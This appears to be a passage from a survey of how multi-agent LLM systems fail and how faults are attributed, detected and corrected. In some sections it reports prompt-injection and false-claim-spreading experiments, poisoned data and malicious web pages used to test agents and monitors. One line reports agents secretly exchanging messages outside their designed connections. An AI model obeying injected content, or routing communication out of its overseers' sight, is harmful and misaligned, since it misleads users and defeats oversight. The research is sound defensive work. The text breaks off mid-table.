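Testing every possible replacement takes many runs, so it helps to know which agent matters most. *Agents that Matter* (2026) estimates this by removing one agent at a time or giving it a different model, such as the small Llama-3.1-8B. It compares two measures of importance. The simpler one changes an agent while the rest of the team stays intact, and the other averages the agent's contribution over different combinations of agents. With model replacement, the two full rankings agreed only moderately (a correlation of about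 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). But across all the types of change, both methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings, so the simpler one may be enough to decide where to start testing.

Tools change too, and small changes can be the hardest to notice. Xu and colleagues altered the tools given to Hunyuan-3-High, for example by rewriting the description of a file reader so that it falsely claimed to open only certain file types. False descriptions reduced the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 points when a tool was missing. With 19 runs in each group, these are net losses of four runs and one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It makes sense that false descriptions did more harm, because the tool still works and produces no error message, whereas a missing tool is obvious.

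### Corrupted model weights

A model can also change by accident when hardware faults flip bits in the memory that stores its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The error correction in modern graphics processors typically repairs one flipped bit but not two. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) therefore flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight before each faulted run. The damage remained for the whole run and could affect every model call. They tested three open models with 27 to 30 billion parameters on 218 tasks, in 6,814 runs with and without faults.

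The damage was often small. On HomeBench, a benchmark of smart-home commands, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. But its average output length grew by 51.3%, mostly because of "token storms", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with perturbed inputs. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per successful run on average because a few runs used far more, although the median hardly changed. Operators who track only success rates or median token use could miss both problems.

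On AgentDojo, where agents use tools over several turns, they still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered from token storms, partly because the test software ended a run when a turn contained no valid action. A few faults produced fluent, valid-looking actions with a wrong number or recipient.

One corrupted weight also made Qwen3.6-27B easier to attack. Attacks that hid instructions in the agent's data succeeded 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0%, while the agent did its ordinary tasks as well as before. The researchers chose this weight because it had already led to a successful attack. The attack success rate hardly changed across random faults.

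Rubey and colleagues tested only single agents. In a team, the effect of a corrupted weight would probably depend on whether the agents share one copy of the model in memory. If they do, the corruption affects the verifier as well as the worker. If they use separate copies, the other copies stay intact, and the agents using them may detect the error.

### Searching for untested interactions

In all of these tests, the researchers chose what to change. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied tests and concentrates on those that reach new behavior. The main obstacle is that most teams have no formal specification, so a program has nothing to check the results against.

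FLARE uses a language model to derive a specification from the team's source code, including the agents' prompts. The specification covers the agents' tasks, tool use, permitted speaking order and stopping condition. A second step lists each agent's possible behaviors and the valid speaking orders. FLARE then generates starting tasks and runs the team on them. To create variants of these tests, it changes one agent's model or temperature or, where the design allows it, the initial order of the agents. It keeps the task fixed because a different task could make the specification invalid. If a variant covers new behavior, FLARE becomes more likely to select the test it came from and that type of change again. After the runs, one agent compares the logs with the specification, and another reviews the violations it reports.

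An example is ShortsMaker, a team of four agents that produces short videos. The director agent has to make the video and then end the session. But the team's settings do not allow an agent to speak twice in a row, so the director can't end the session after making the video, and the team gets stuck in a loop. No agent is faulty, and testing each agent on its own would miss the problem.

Hui and colleagues applied FLARE to 16 small open-source applications built with AutoGen. Human reviewers judged 61 of the 64 parts of the specifications correct. The tests covered 96.9% of the speaking orders on FLARE's list, compared with 87.4% for the best existing tool. They exposed 5 crashes and 56 other failures:

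| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly | 25 |
| Wrong or missing tool call | 16 |
| The team stopped too early or too late | 11 |
| Agents spoke in the wrong order | 4 |

In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyze property listings in Rome used data for Milan. The existing tools found only crashes because they had no specification for recognizing other kinds of failure.

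The count of 56 failures is less certain than the accuracy of the specifications, because the paper reports no human check of the failures. FLARE reported 67 when it ran on Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1. The stronger model may have found more real failures or raised more false alarms. The published breakdown also doesn't show how many failures occurred only after FLARE had changed a model or a temperature, so some may never happen with the developers' settings.

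## Failures observed without fault injection

A tester who injects a fault knows what caused the damage. Records of ordinary failures seldom prove the cause, but they show which faults occur in practice and how often, which injection does not. Suppose the forum team attempts 100 questions with no injected fault and fails on 40. The worker repeated a search in 24 of the 40 failed runs (60%) and in 33 of the 60 successful runs (55%), so repetition explains very little. Researchers who collected only the failed runs could not make this comparison and could mistake repetition for the main problem.

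### A taxonomy of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistance. The frameworks ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all now several generations old.

The researchers developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories, using grounded theory, a social-science method that derives categories from the data. Expert annotators read about 150 traces, described what went wrong, and grouped and revised the descriptions. Human annotators who applied the finished definitions agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels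 was lower, at 0.77.

| Category | Share of labels | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

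These are shares of all labels, not of runs, since one trace can have several labels. They depend on the mix of systems and tasks in the collection. They do not measure severity, because a repeated step that may only waste time counts the same as a wrong check that can ruin the answer.

Injection studies concentrate on faults quite different from those observed without injection. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, five of the six faults damaged the evidence handoff. In MAST, withholding information from another agent accounts for under 1% of labels and ignoring another agent's input for about 2%. Damaged handoffs may be rare, but these shares are probably low at least partly because such damage is hard to see in a trace. An annotator can spot a missing date, for example, only by comparing the message with everything its sender had read. A labelling model's mistakes also matter most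 for rare failure modes.

A worker may repeat a search because of a poor design or a weak model, so the label "system design" doesn't establish the cause. Cemri and colleagues tested the effect of design by changing ChatDev but keeping its model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a check against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6. Design therefore seems to matter, but these gains match only three and five more successes on 32 tasks, which could partly be luck. ChatDev still failed most of the tasks after either change.

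### Later additions

Later work has mostly added to the taxonomy instead of repeating the count with newer models, so it is unclear whether the shares still hold. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares the failures in its experiments with MAST. In one forecasting team, an agent gave up a correct minority view after its peers criticized it, which fits the category of misalignment between agents. In another, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which the paper could not match to any single MAST mode.

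*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a separate taxonomy of communication failures in multi-round discussions. It allows several labels per run because causes often interact. Its data contain only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so, as in the hypothetical example of repeated searches, readers can't tell whether the same problems also occur in successful runs.

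Some failures are simple format errors. *MASLab* (2025), a common code base for multi-agent methods, examined why AgentVerse did unusually badly with Qwen-2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. AgentVerse starts each task with a recruiting step, in which the model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format, and the model often got the format wrong. These errors made up 22% to 57% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. MAST has no separate failure mode for them, although a simple program can detect them and ask for another attempt.

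### Whether false statements grow along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked how naturally occurring errors developed after they appeared, using three models that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The main test had 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three.

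The researchers split each answer into short factual claims. They scored each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported or false), using both a comparison with reference facts and a language model as judge. The hallucination score $H$ of an answer is the average over its claims. The amplification factor of a chain with $L$ agents is the last answer's score divided by the first answer's:

$$A_L = \frac{H(o_L)}{H(o_1)}.$$

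A factor above 1 means hallucination grew. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64, while the factor in the two-agent chains was 0.84. Factual accuracy, which the study measured separately, also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that passing an answer along a chain suppresses hallucination but also loses some correct detail.

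However, the agents did not all use the same model, and in the main test GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first and Llama-3-70B last. The average score for the first position exactly matches GPT-5.3's average, and the average for the third and final position exactly matches Llama-3-70B's. The fall in the score could therefore come from revision or from ending with a lower-scoring model.

A smaller comparison helps to separate the two explanations, because it varied the order:

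| Last agent | Final hallucination score in the two possible orders | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 had an average hallucination score of 0.418 and an accuracy of 0.792 as the first agent. When it was the last agent, its hallucination score was 0.08 to 0.09 lower and its accuracy was almost the same. This suggests that the chain caused a little over half of the 0.15 fall in hallucination score in the main test, and the choice of last model caused the rest. It also suggests that the small loss of accuracy came mostly from ending with Llama, not from revision.

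The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what happened to each one:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| "Overcorrected" a true claim | 3.8% |
| Transformed a claim in some other way | 1.6% |

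Correction was therefore about five times as common as amplification. But deleting claims can also lower the score, so an answer that leaves out every doubtful detail would do very well. In its reference comparison, the method also gives a claim the maximum score if no reference fact is similar enough, even when the claim is true. Differences between topics may therefore partly reflect how complete the reference facts are.

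Jamshidi and colleagues' result is much more reassuring than that of Xie and colleagues, whose planted notice reached every agent in five of six frameworks. Much of the difference is probably due to which agents had access to the correct information. Each of Jamshidi and colleagues' agents had learned about photosynthesis in training and could correct an earlier answer from its own knowledge. In the forum team, only the worker has seen the date of the post, so no later agent can correct a wrong date from memory. Even for general knowledge, a single model with retrieved documents was more accurate (0.815) than the chain (0.769).

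### Error amplification by topology

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. The six benchmarks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every design used the same prompts and tools, and teams received the same total computing budget as single agents.

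Besides supervised (centralized) and fully connected (decentralized) teams, the study tested two other team designs. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers also send some messages directly to each other.

The study defines two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor compares failure rates:

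$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}},$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. The trace-level factor is meant to capture how much extra work failures of coordination cause, and Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the traces. The task-level values in this table follow from the published average success rates:

| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor | Reasoning turns per task |
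|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes, since they failed only 18% more often than single agents. Decentralized teams had a higher trace-level factor than centralized ones but solved slightly more tasks. (The paper gives the task-level factor as about 1.1 to 1.3, which only the independent teams match in these averages. Kim and colleagues may have averaged the benchmarks differently.)

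It is also unclear what the trace-level factor measures. It is highest for independent teams, yet the same study reports no coordination failures in those teams, because their agents do not coordinate. The factor had no significant effect of its own in the study's statistical model of success ($p = 0.66$), but the model was unlikely to detect one reliably. It uses a single value per design for all six benchmarks, so it cannot easily separate amplification from the other differences between designs.

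The type of task mattered more than the topology. On financial analysis, where agents can research different sources in parallel, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, which multiplied the task failure rate by 0.57. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, which multiplied the failure rate by 1.92. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Because the total budget was fixed, communication between agents left less of it for solving the task. A team with a larger budget might lose less.

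An orchestrator did help agents use information established earlier. Agents failed to do so in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone, but in only 8.3% in centralized teams. Coordination also introduces errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where more channels between agents gave them more ways to misunderstand each other.

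### Naming the responsible agent and step

To repair a system, developers need to know where a run went wrong. Failure attribution is the task of reading the trace of a failed run and naming the responsible agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which a method names the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

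The first widely used test was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two systems using GPT-4o, each labeled with one decisive step. The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Human annotators have to read long traces to produce such labels, so *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) generated labelled failures automatically. The researchers started with successful runs by teams using GPT-4o-mini. A language model then introduced errors based on the 14 modes of MAST, either by changing what an agent read or by replacing its response. The researchers kept the runs that then failed and labelled them with the injected errors. This produced 9,533 labelled failures from six frameworks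 and six benchmarks, about 50 times as many as in Who&When.

Models trained on the Aegis data improved at attributing failures, on held-out Aegis runs and on Who&When. Kong and colleagues report that some matched or exceeded proprietary models ten times their size. The gain on Who&When matters more because its failures occurred without injection.

Some Aegis labels may list errors that did not cause the failure. Kong and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any failure would be caused directly by the injected error. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs still vary at that setting, so some of these runs might have failed without the injected error. When a run contains two injected errors, the label lists both even if one did no harm. The labels also give the agent and the type of error but not the step, which is harder to identify.

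Several methods from 2026 try to find the step responsible for a failure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps with a small model that generates no text. It outperformed methods based on large language models at finding this step in Who&When, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. However, existing methods found the right step less than 56% of the time in the AgentChaos tests, where the injected fault was known. *DCFA* (2026) points out that methods relying on a language model's own reasoning get worse as traces grow longer, which is when developers need the most help.

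### When several corrections would have saved the run

Part of the difficulty is that a failed run may not have one responsible step. The usual definition relies on a counterfactual. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) sets $\Delta_{i,t} = 1$ if correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$ would have turned the failure into a success, and $\Delta_{i,t} = 0$ otherwise. The root cause is the earliest such step:

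$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t} = 1}{\arg\min}\; t.$$

In the forum example, suppose the worker leaves the dates out of its message, the verifier approves the message, and the decision agent chooses Book A. The answer would have been Book B if the worker had included the dates, the verifier had rejected the message, or the decision agent had asked for the dates. All three steps meet the condition, and the worker is at fault under the definition only because it acted first.

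*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Under this definition, neither the worker nor the verifier is responsible, because after each of them acted, a later agent could still have asked for the dates. Failure became inevitable only when the decision agent gave the final answer, so that agent is responsible. Two methods could therefore name agents at opposite ends of the chain for the same trace and each be correct under its benchmark's definition, so their accuracy scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

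Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the worker had left out the dates and the decision agent had also ignored the words "this year" in the question, correcting either mistake alone would still have led to Book A. Then $\Delta_{i,t}$ is 0 at every step, and no agent is responsible under the usual definition. *ASCon* (2026) avoids both problems by predicting a set of faulty agents, each with its steps and types of error. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) also treats a single agent-step pair as a starting point that researchers can extend to several interacting causes.

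Because language models' outputs are random, "would have succeeded" is a probability. Suppose the team restarts ten times from the worker's incomplete message and succeeds four times, because the verifier sometimes detects the gap. With a corrected message, it succeeds nine times out of ten. In this example, the worker's mistake lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points. One successful run after a correction is weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure, since the team might have succeeded from the same point without the correction. Establishing the cause of a natural failure therefore requires repeated runs from a saved state, with and without the correction.

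The earliest mistake, which DCFA describes as the most actionable point for repair, is not necessarily the best one to fix. Repairing that mistake is reasonable when it is an isolated bug. But if five workers each omit something different, one verifier that checks for required fields may prevent more failures than changing all five workers' prompts.

### What operators report

Companies that run multi-agent systems see failures that benchmarks may miss, but their reports are engineering accounts, not controlled studies. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate each other's work. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip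 crisis while two others both researched current supply chains.

Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also added rules for matching the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question. Subagents could save their results in files, so less information got lost passing through the lead agent. Anthropic added retries and checkpoints to handle crashes and failing tools.

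The finished system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test. But multi-agent systems like this one used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens. It is impossible to tell which changes helped because Anthropic does not report how often each failure occurred before and after them.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, describes a different problem in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). It first let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, where each agent locked a task before working on it. Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a scheme that let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it.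 This made the system less fragile, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor solved this by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them. It also removed a role meant to integrate the workers' changes and control their quality, because that role caused more delays than it prevented. This is a counterexample to the advice to add a checker, though Cursor doesn't report error rates with and without the role. The new design kept hundreds of agents working on one project for weeks, but the agents still needed regular fresh starts because they drifted from their goals.

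Operators cannot assume that agents are connected only as designed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other turned out to be exchanging messages. A test based on the designed connections would have missed every error that travelled through the unplanned ones.

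## Trials of methods that catch and correct wrong information

Finding the faulty step in the record of a failed run helps developers improve the next version, but it comes too late for the user. To save a run in progress, a team of agents has to notice wrong content, stop other agents from using it, and get correct content to replace it. In the forum example, a verifier that notices the missing dates but passes the message on has done only the first of these. If it rejects the message but no agent visits the forum again, the user gets no answer.

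Detecting false statements does very little by itself. Xie and colleagues built a filter to stop false statements from spreading, then removed one part of it at a time. Without the part that blocks messages and sends them back, the agents kept the false statement out of the final result in 3.1% of runs, barely better than the 2.2% with no filter. The checks still ran and made each run use almost five times as many tokens.

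### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of adding checks to a team. Challenger is a passage in every agent's instructions that allows it to dispute what it receives, since many agents otherwise just carry out their assigned task. Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts all messages, looks for errors and corrects them. The researchers tried both methods on 164 programming problems with two of their more vulnerable systems, Self-collaboration (a chain) and Camel (two agents taking turns). These are Self-collaboration's scores with GPT-3.5:

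| | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Corrupted instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract says that the methods recover "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents. The figure is actually the share of the lost score that the team won back when it used both methods against corrupted instructions:

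$$\frac{75.0 - 43.3}{76.2 - 43.3} = 96.4\%.$$

The faulty coder reduced the number of problems the team solved from 125 to 71, and the two methods together raised it to 123. With altered messages, the team recovered 93% of the lost score. Inspector did better against corrupted instructions and Challenger against altered messages, but the differences were only six or seven problems.

Huang and colleagues report that both methods also helped Camel. When there was no fault, the methods changed either system's score by at most 1.6 points, so false alarms did little harm. The comparison covers scores but not the extra computation each method needs. Inspector needs at least one more model call for every message it checks. Challenger itself only makes the prompts longer, but each dispute can add another round of messages.

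Programming is a favourable test for these methods, because an agent that notices a bug can usually correct it from the task description. In the forum team, only the worker has seen the post's date, so another agent that notices a wrong date may not be able to correct it.

### A filter that records where claims come from

Xie and colleagues' filter, which they call a genealogy-based governance layer, works on the messages and leaves the agents and their connections unchanged. GPT-4o-mini splits each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. The layer stores every claim in a lineage graph, which records who made it, when, and which other claims it supports or contradicts. The graph also separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. A small language model then compares each new claim with the confirmed ones and gives it a colour:

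- **Green:** The confirmed claims imply it, so the layer passes it on.
- **Red:** It contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- **Yellow:** The confirmed claims neither imply nor contradict it.

How the layer treats yellow claims depends on its mode. In Speed mode, it passes them on with a warning label. In Strict mode, it checks all of them by searching a knowledge base and having GPT-4o-mini judge the result. In Balanced mode, it checks only those from influential agents, such as those that summarize or make decisions. If a sender keeps repeating a red claim, the layer eventually removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

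In the forum team, the claim "the 900-vote post is from this year" would probably start as yellow. Speed would pass it on with a label, and Strict could reject it only if the knowledge base contained the post's date.

The trial used MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and ran 60 tasks twice in each condition. The researchers worded the injected claim as a plain statement, as company policy or as an urgent security fix. They compared the layer with three other defences. In Reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail replaces any message it classifies as unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks only whether messages follow permitted routes.

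| Defence | Results without the false claim | Usable results without the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

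AGrail kept the false claim out of most results, but the team seldom ended up with a usable result because AGrail blocked wrong content without helping the team replace it.

According to the abstract, the governance layer prevents infection in "at least 89% of runs", but this is the average for the weakest mode. With LangGraph and the company-policy wording, Speed prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs. With LangGraph and the security wording, all three modes prevented it in 76.7% of runs, so the extra checks in Strict made no difference. The averages also include the plain claims, which rarely reached the final result even without a defence. For the two persuasive wordings, the false claim appeared in the final result in about 98% of unprotected runs, compared with 14% under Speed and 7% under Strict.

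The Speed mode did surprisingly well, given that it never looks up uncertain claims. Either the injected claims often contradicted something the layer had already confirmed, or the warning labels made the agents more careful. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, might not contradict anything the layer has confirmed.

Xie and colleagues also fitted their spreading equations to protected runs. In LangGraph, Speed lowered the transmission probability $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. The layer was also meant to raise the correction probability $\delta$, but the fitted value fell from 0.08 to zero. The equations therefore imply that the layer slows the claim's spread but doesn't help agents drop it, so the claim could spread further in a longer run.

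The paper reports no false-alarm rate for runs without an injected claim, but it includes a small test of the model that assigns the colours, mostly on claims from real logs. The model wrongly marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green. The published percentages imply that it recognized only about half of the supported claims, and they are consistent with a test set of just 52 claims. A correct claim that is not marked green can still be accepted, but in Strict it needs at least one more check. In the test that removed parts of the layer, unprotected runs used 7,365 tokens on average. As a rough comparison, Speed uses about three times as many tokens and Strict about eight times as many.

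### A monitor for abnormal runs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster detector. It learns what normal runs of an application look like and raises an alarm when a run looks different, without checking whether any statement is true.

The detector uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs reconstructs similar runs well and unusual runs badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. One autoencoder takes execution data, such as running times, token counts and tool failures. Another processes numerical representations of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

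Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They tested the detector on sets of 200 runs, half of them abnormal, with agents running on GPT-4o mini. The table gives the results of the combined detector and the accuracy of GPT-4o as a judge of the same runs:

| Problem | Abnormal runs detected | False alarms on normal runs | Detector accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
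|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Social bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 84.2% | 23.8% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Malicious text on a web page | 94.2% | 6.0% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| Poisoned database | 60.8% | 65.4% | 47.7% | 79.7% |

On average, the detector was right 75.0% of the time and raised false alarms on 26.7% of normal runs. It did best when the problem changed how the system ran. The malicious web page, for example, used up time and tokens by sending agents from one link to another. The poisoned database changed only what the agents read. On that problem, the combined detector did slightly worse than chance, while the autoencoder that reads only text reached 71.5%.

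False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in a test where half the runs are abnormal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are abnormal. At the average rates, the detector would catch about 38 of them and raise about 254 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be right. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that examines each alarm, which they report removes about 60% of the false ones. In this example, that would leave about 100 false alarms and at most about 38 correct ones.

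LumiMAS takes 0.057 seconds on average to judge the log of a whole run, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest judge based on a language model. Because the tests used complete logs, they don't show how long after an error the alarm would come. An alarm at the end of a run can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it comes too late to keep one agent from misleading another. LumiMAS also does not repair anything, although it uses another language model to suggest which agent caused the problem.

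The detector needs retraining when normal behavior changes. Rephrasing an agent's description had little effect, but adding a weather tool to a travel-planning team clearly reduced the detector's performance. Training takes minutes on a graphics processor, so most of the effort probably goes into collecting enough new normal runs.

### Protecting delivery and evidence separately

Zhou and colleagues tested protection against their communication faults in 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection resends lost messages and discards duplicates, so a repeated message does not repeat an action. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires. If any of it is missing or inconsistent, it rejects the message and gets the evidence again.

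| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| Message never arrives | 0% | 100% (execution-side) |
| Message arrives twice | 0% | 100% (execution-side) |
| Evidence incomplete | 55.6% | 100% (evidence) |
| Evidence has the wrong identity | 50.0% | 100% (evidence) |
| Evidence outdated | 100% | – |

Execution-side protection alone recovered 67.9% of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and evidence protection alone recovered the other 32.1%. The two mechanisms fix different problems, and using both recovered all the failures. The figures are consistent with 36 runs for each fault, which would mean that the two delivery faults caused 72 failures and the two evidence faults caused 34. The percentages therefore depend on the mix of faults tested, and they do not show that execution-side protection is twice as useful.

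The success rates of about 50% for faulty evidence also obscure a large difference between workflows. In a targeted test, the Sequential workflow, where all evidence passes through the verifier, succeeded in 5.6% of runs with these faults. The Flat workflow, which sends a second copy of the evidence directly to the decision agent, succeeded in every run.

That perfect score in Flat is misleading because the team accepted wrong evidence at an intermediate step in 97.2% of the runs. The final answers were right because the direct copy was intact. Evidence protection eliminated the wrong acceptances and left the success rate at 100%. This benefit doesn't show in the final answers, but it could matter to an operator, for instance if the team stores accepted evidence in a shared memory and uses it for later questions.

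On tasks from the copy of Reddit, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% with incomplete evidence and from 33.3% to 77.8% with altered evidence. Clean runs at the time also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the protection removed the whole measured effect of both faults, but it could not fix tasks that the team fails even without a fault.

Recovery depends on the fault leaving some route to the evidence intact. Zhou and colleagues corrupted more and more of these routes, with 18 runs in each condition:

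| What the fault corrupts | Sequential, unprotected → protected | Flat, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Original handoff | 0 → 18 successes | 18 → 18 |
| Original handoff and recovery deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| All evidence paths | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In Sequential, protection rescued every run when the fault affected only the original handoff, and none when it also affected the delivery of the replacement. Good evidence does not help if it is sent over the connection that damaged the first message, so an operator who knows that a connection is faulty should send the replacement by another route.

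The evidence check raised no false alarms in the clean runs. It fetches new evidence only after a failed check, so it made two fewer web requests per clean run than fetching evidence every time, a reduction of 15.4% in Sequential and 13.3% in Flat. The check probably avoided false alarms largely because the tests specified exactly what each message had to contain. An operator would have to write such a specification for each kind of task, which may not be possible for open-ended research.

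### Whether a checker shares the agents' blind spots

A common objection to checkers is that they often run on the same backbone model as the agents and so may miss the agents' mistakes. Huang and colleagues see an advantage in the shared model because it gives each agent some of the knowledge needed to check the others.

Their results suggest that both views are partly right. With corrupted instructions, the faulty coder cost Self-collaboration 54 successes, and Challenger and Inspector together restored 52. But the team also failed on 39 problems with no fault injected, where the mistakes were GPT-3.5's own. On those runs, the same two methods raised the total by only one success. The model could correct errors that it would not normally make, but it hardly improved on its ordinary mistakes. (This does not prove that it failed to see them. Some of the problems may have been too hard for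 GPT-3.5 to solve even after it had found the error.)

Reflection, in which an agent checks its own message, also did badly in Xie and colleagues' trial. When the false claim was worded persuasively, reflection kept it out of only 0.8% to 19.2% of results. However, the agent still had the persuasive text in its context when it reviewed its message, so using the same model to write and review may not be the only cause. A different model reading that text might also have believed it.

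Using a larger model from the same company as the judge does not reliably catch hallucinations. In Solomon and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o detected only 21.2% of the hallucinating runs by GPT-4o mini agents. GPT-4o mini judged these runs better, even though the same model had produced them. Repeating each task three more times with the agents' own model and comparing the answers detected 82.6% of the hallucinating runs, but also falsely flagged 46.4% of normal runs.

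A checker that uses another company's model may help somewhat, but Kohli found that errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families as within them. None of the trials here isolates the effect of a shared model. A suitable test would collect mistakes that the agents made on their own, without injection, and give them to checkers with the same model and with a different one. Each checker would review the mistakes once with only the original message and once with access to the source. If access to the source helps both checkers much more than changing the model does, operators should spend their money on access to evidence.

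### A second opinion or fresh evidence

A second opinion and fresh evidence protect against different mistakes. Suppose the decision agent in the forum team is about to answer "Book A". The team could ask another agent to review the worker's message, ask the worker to send its message again, or look up the post again. This table is reasoning from the example and not a measured result:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Review of the message | Another copy from the worker | New visit to the forum |
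|---|---|---|---|
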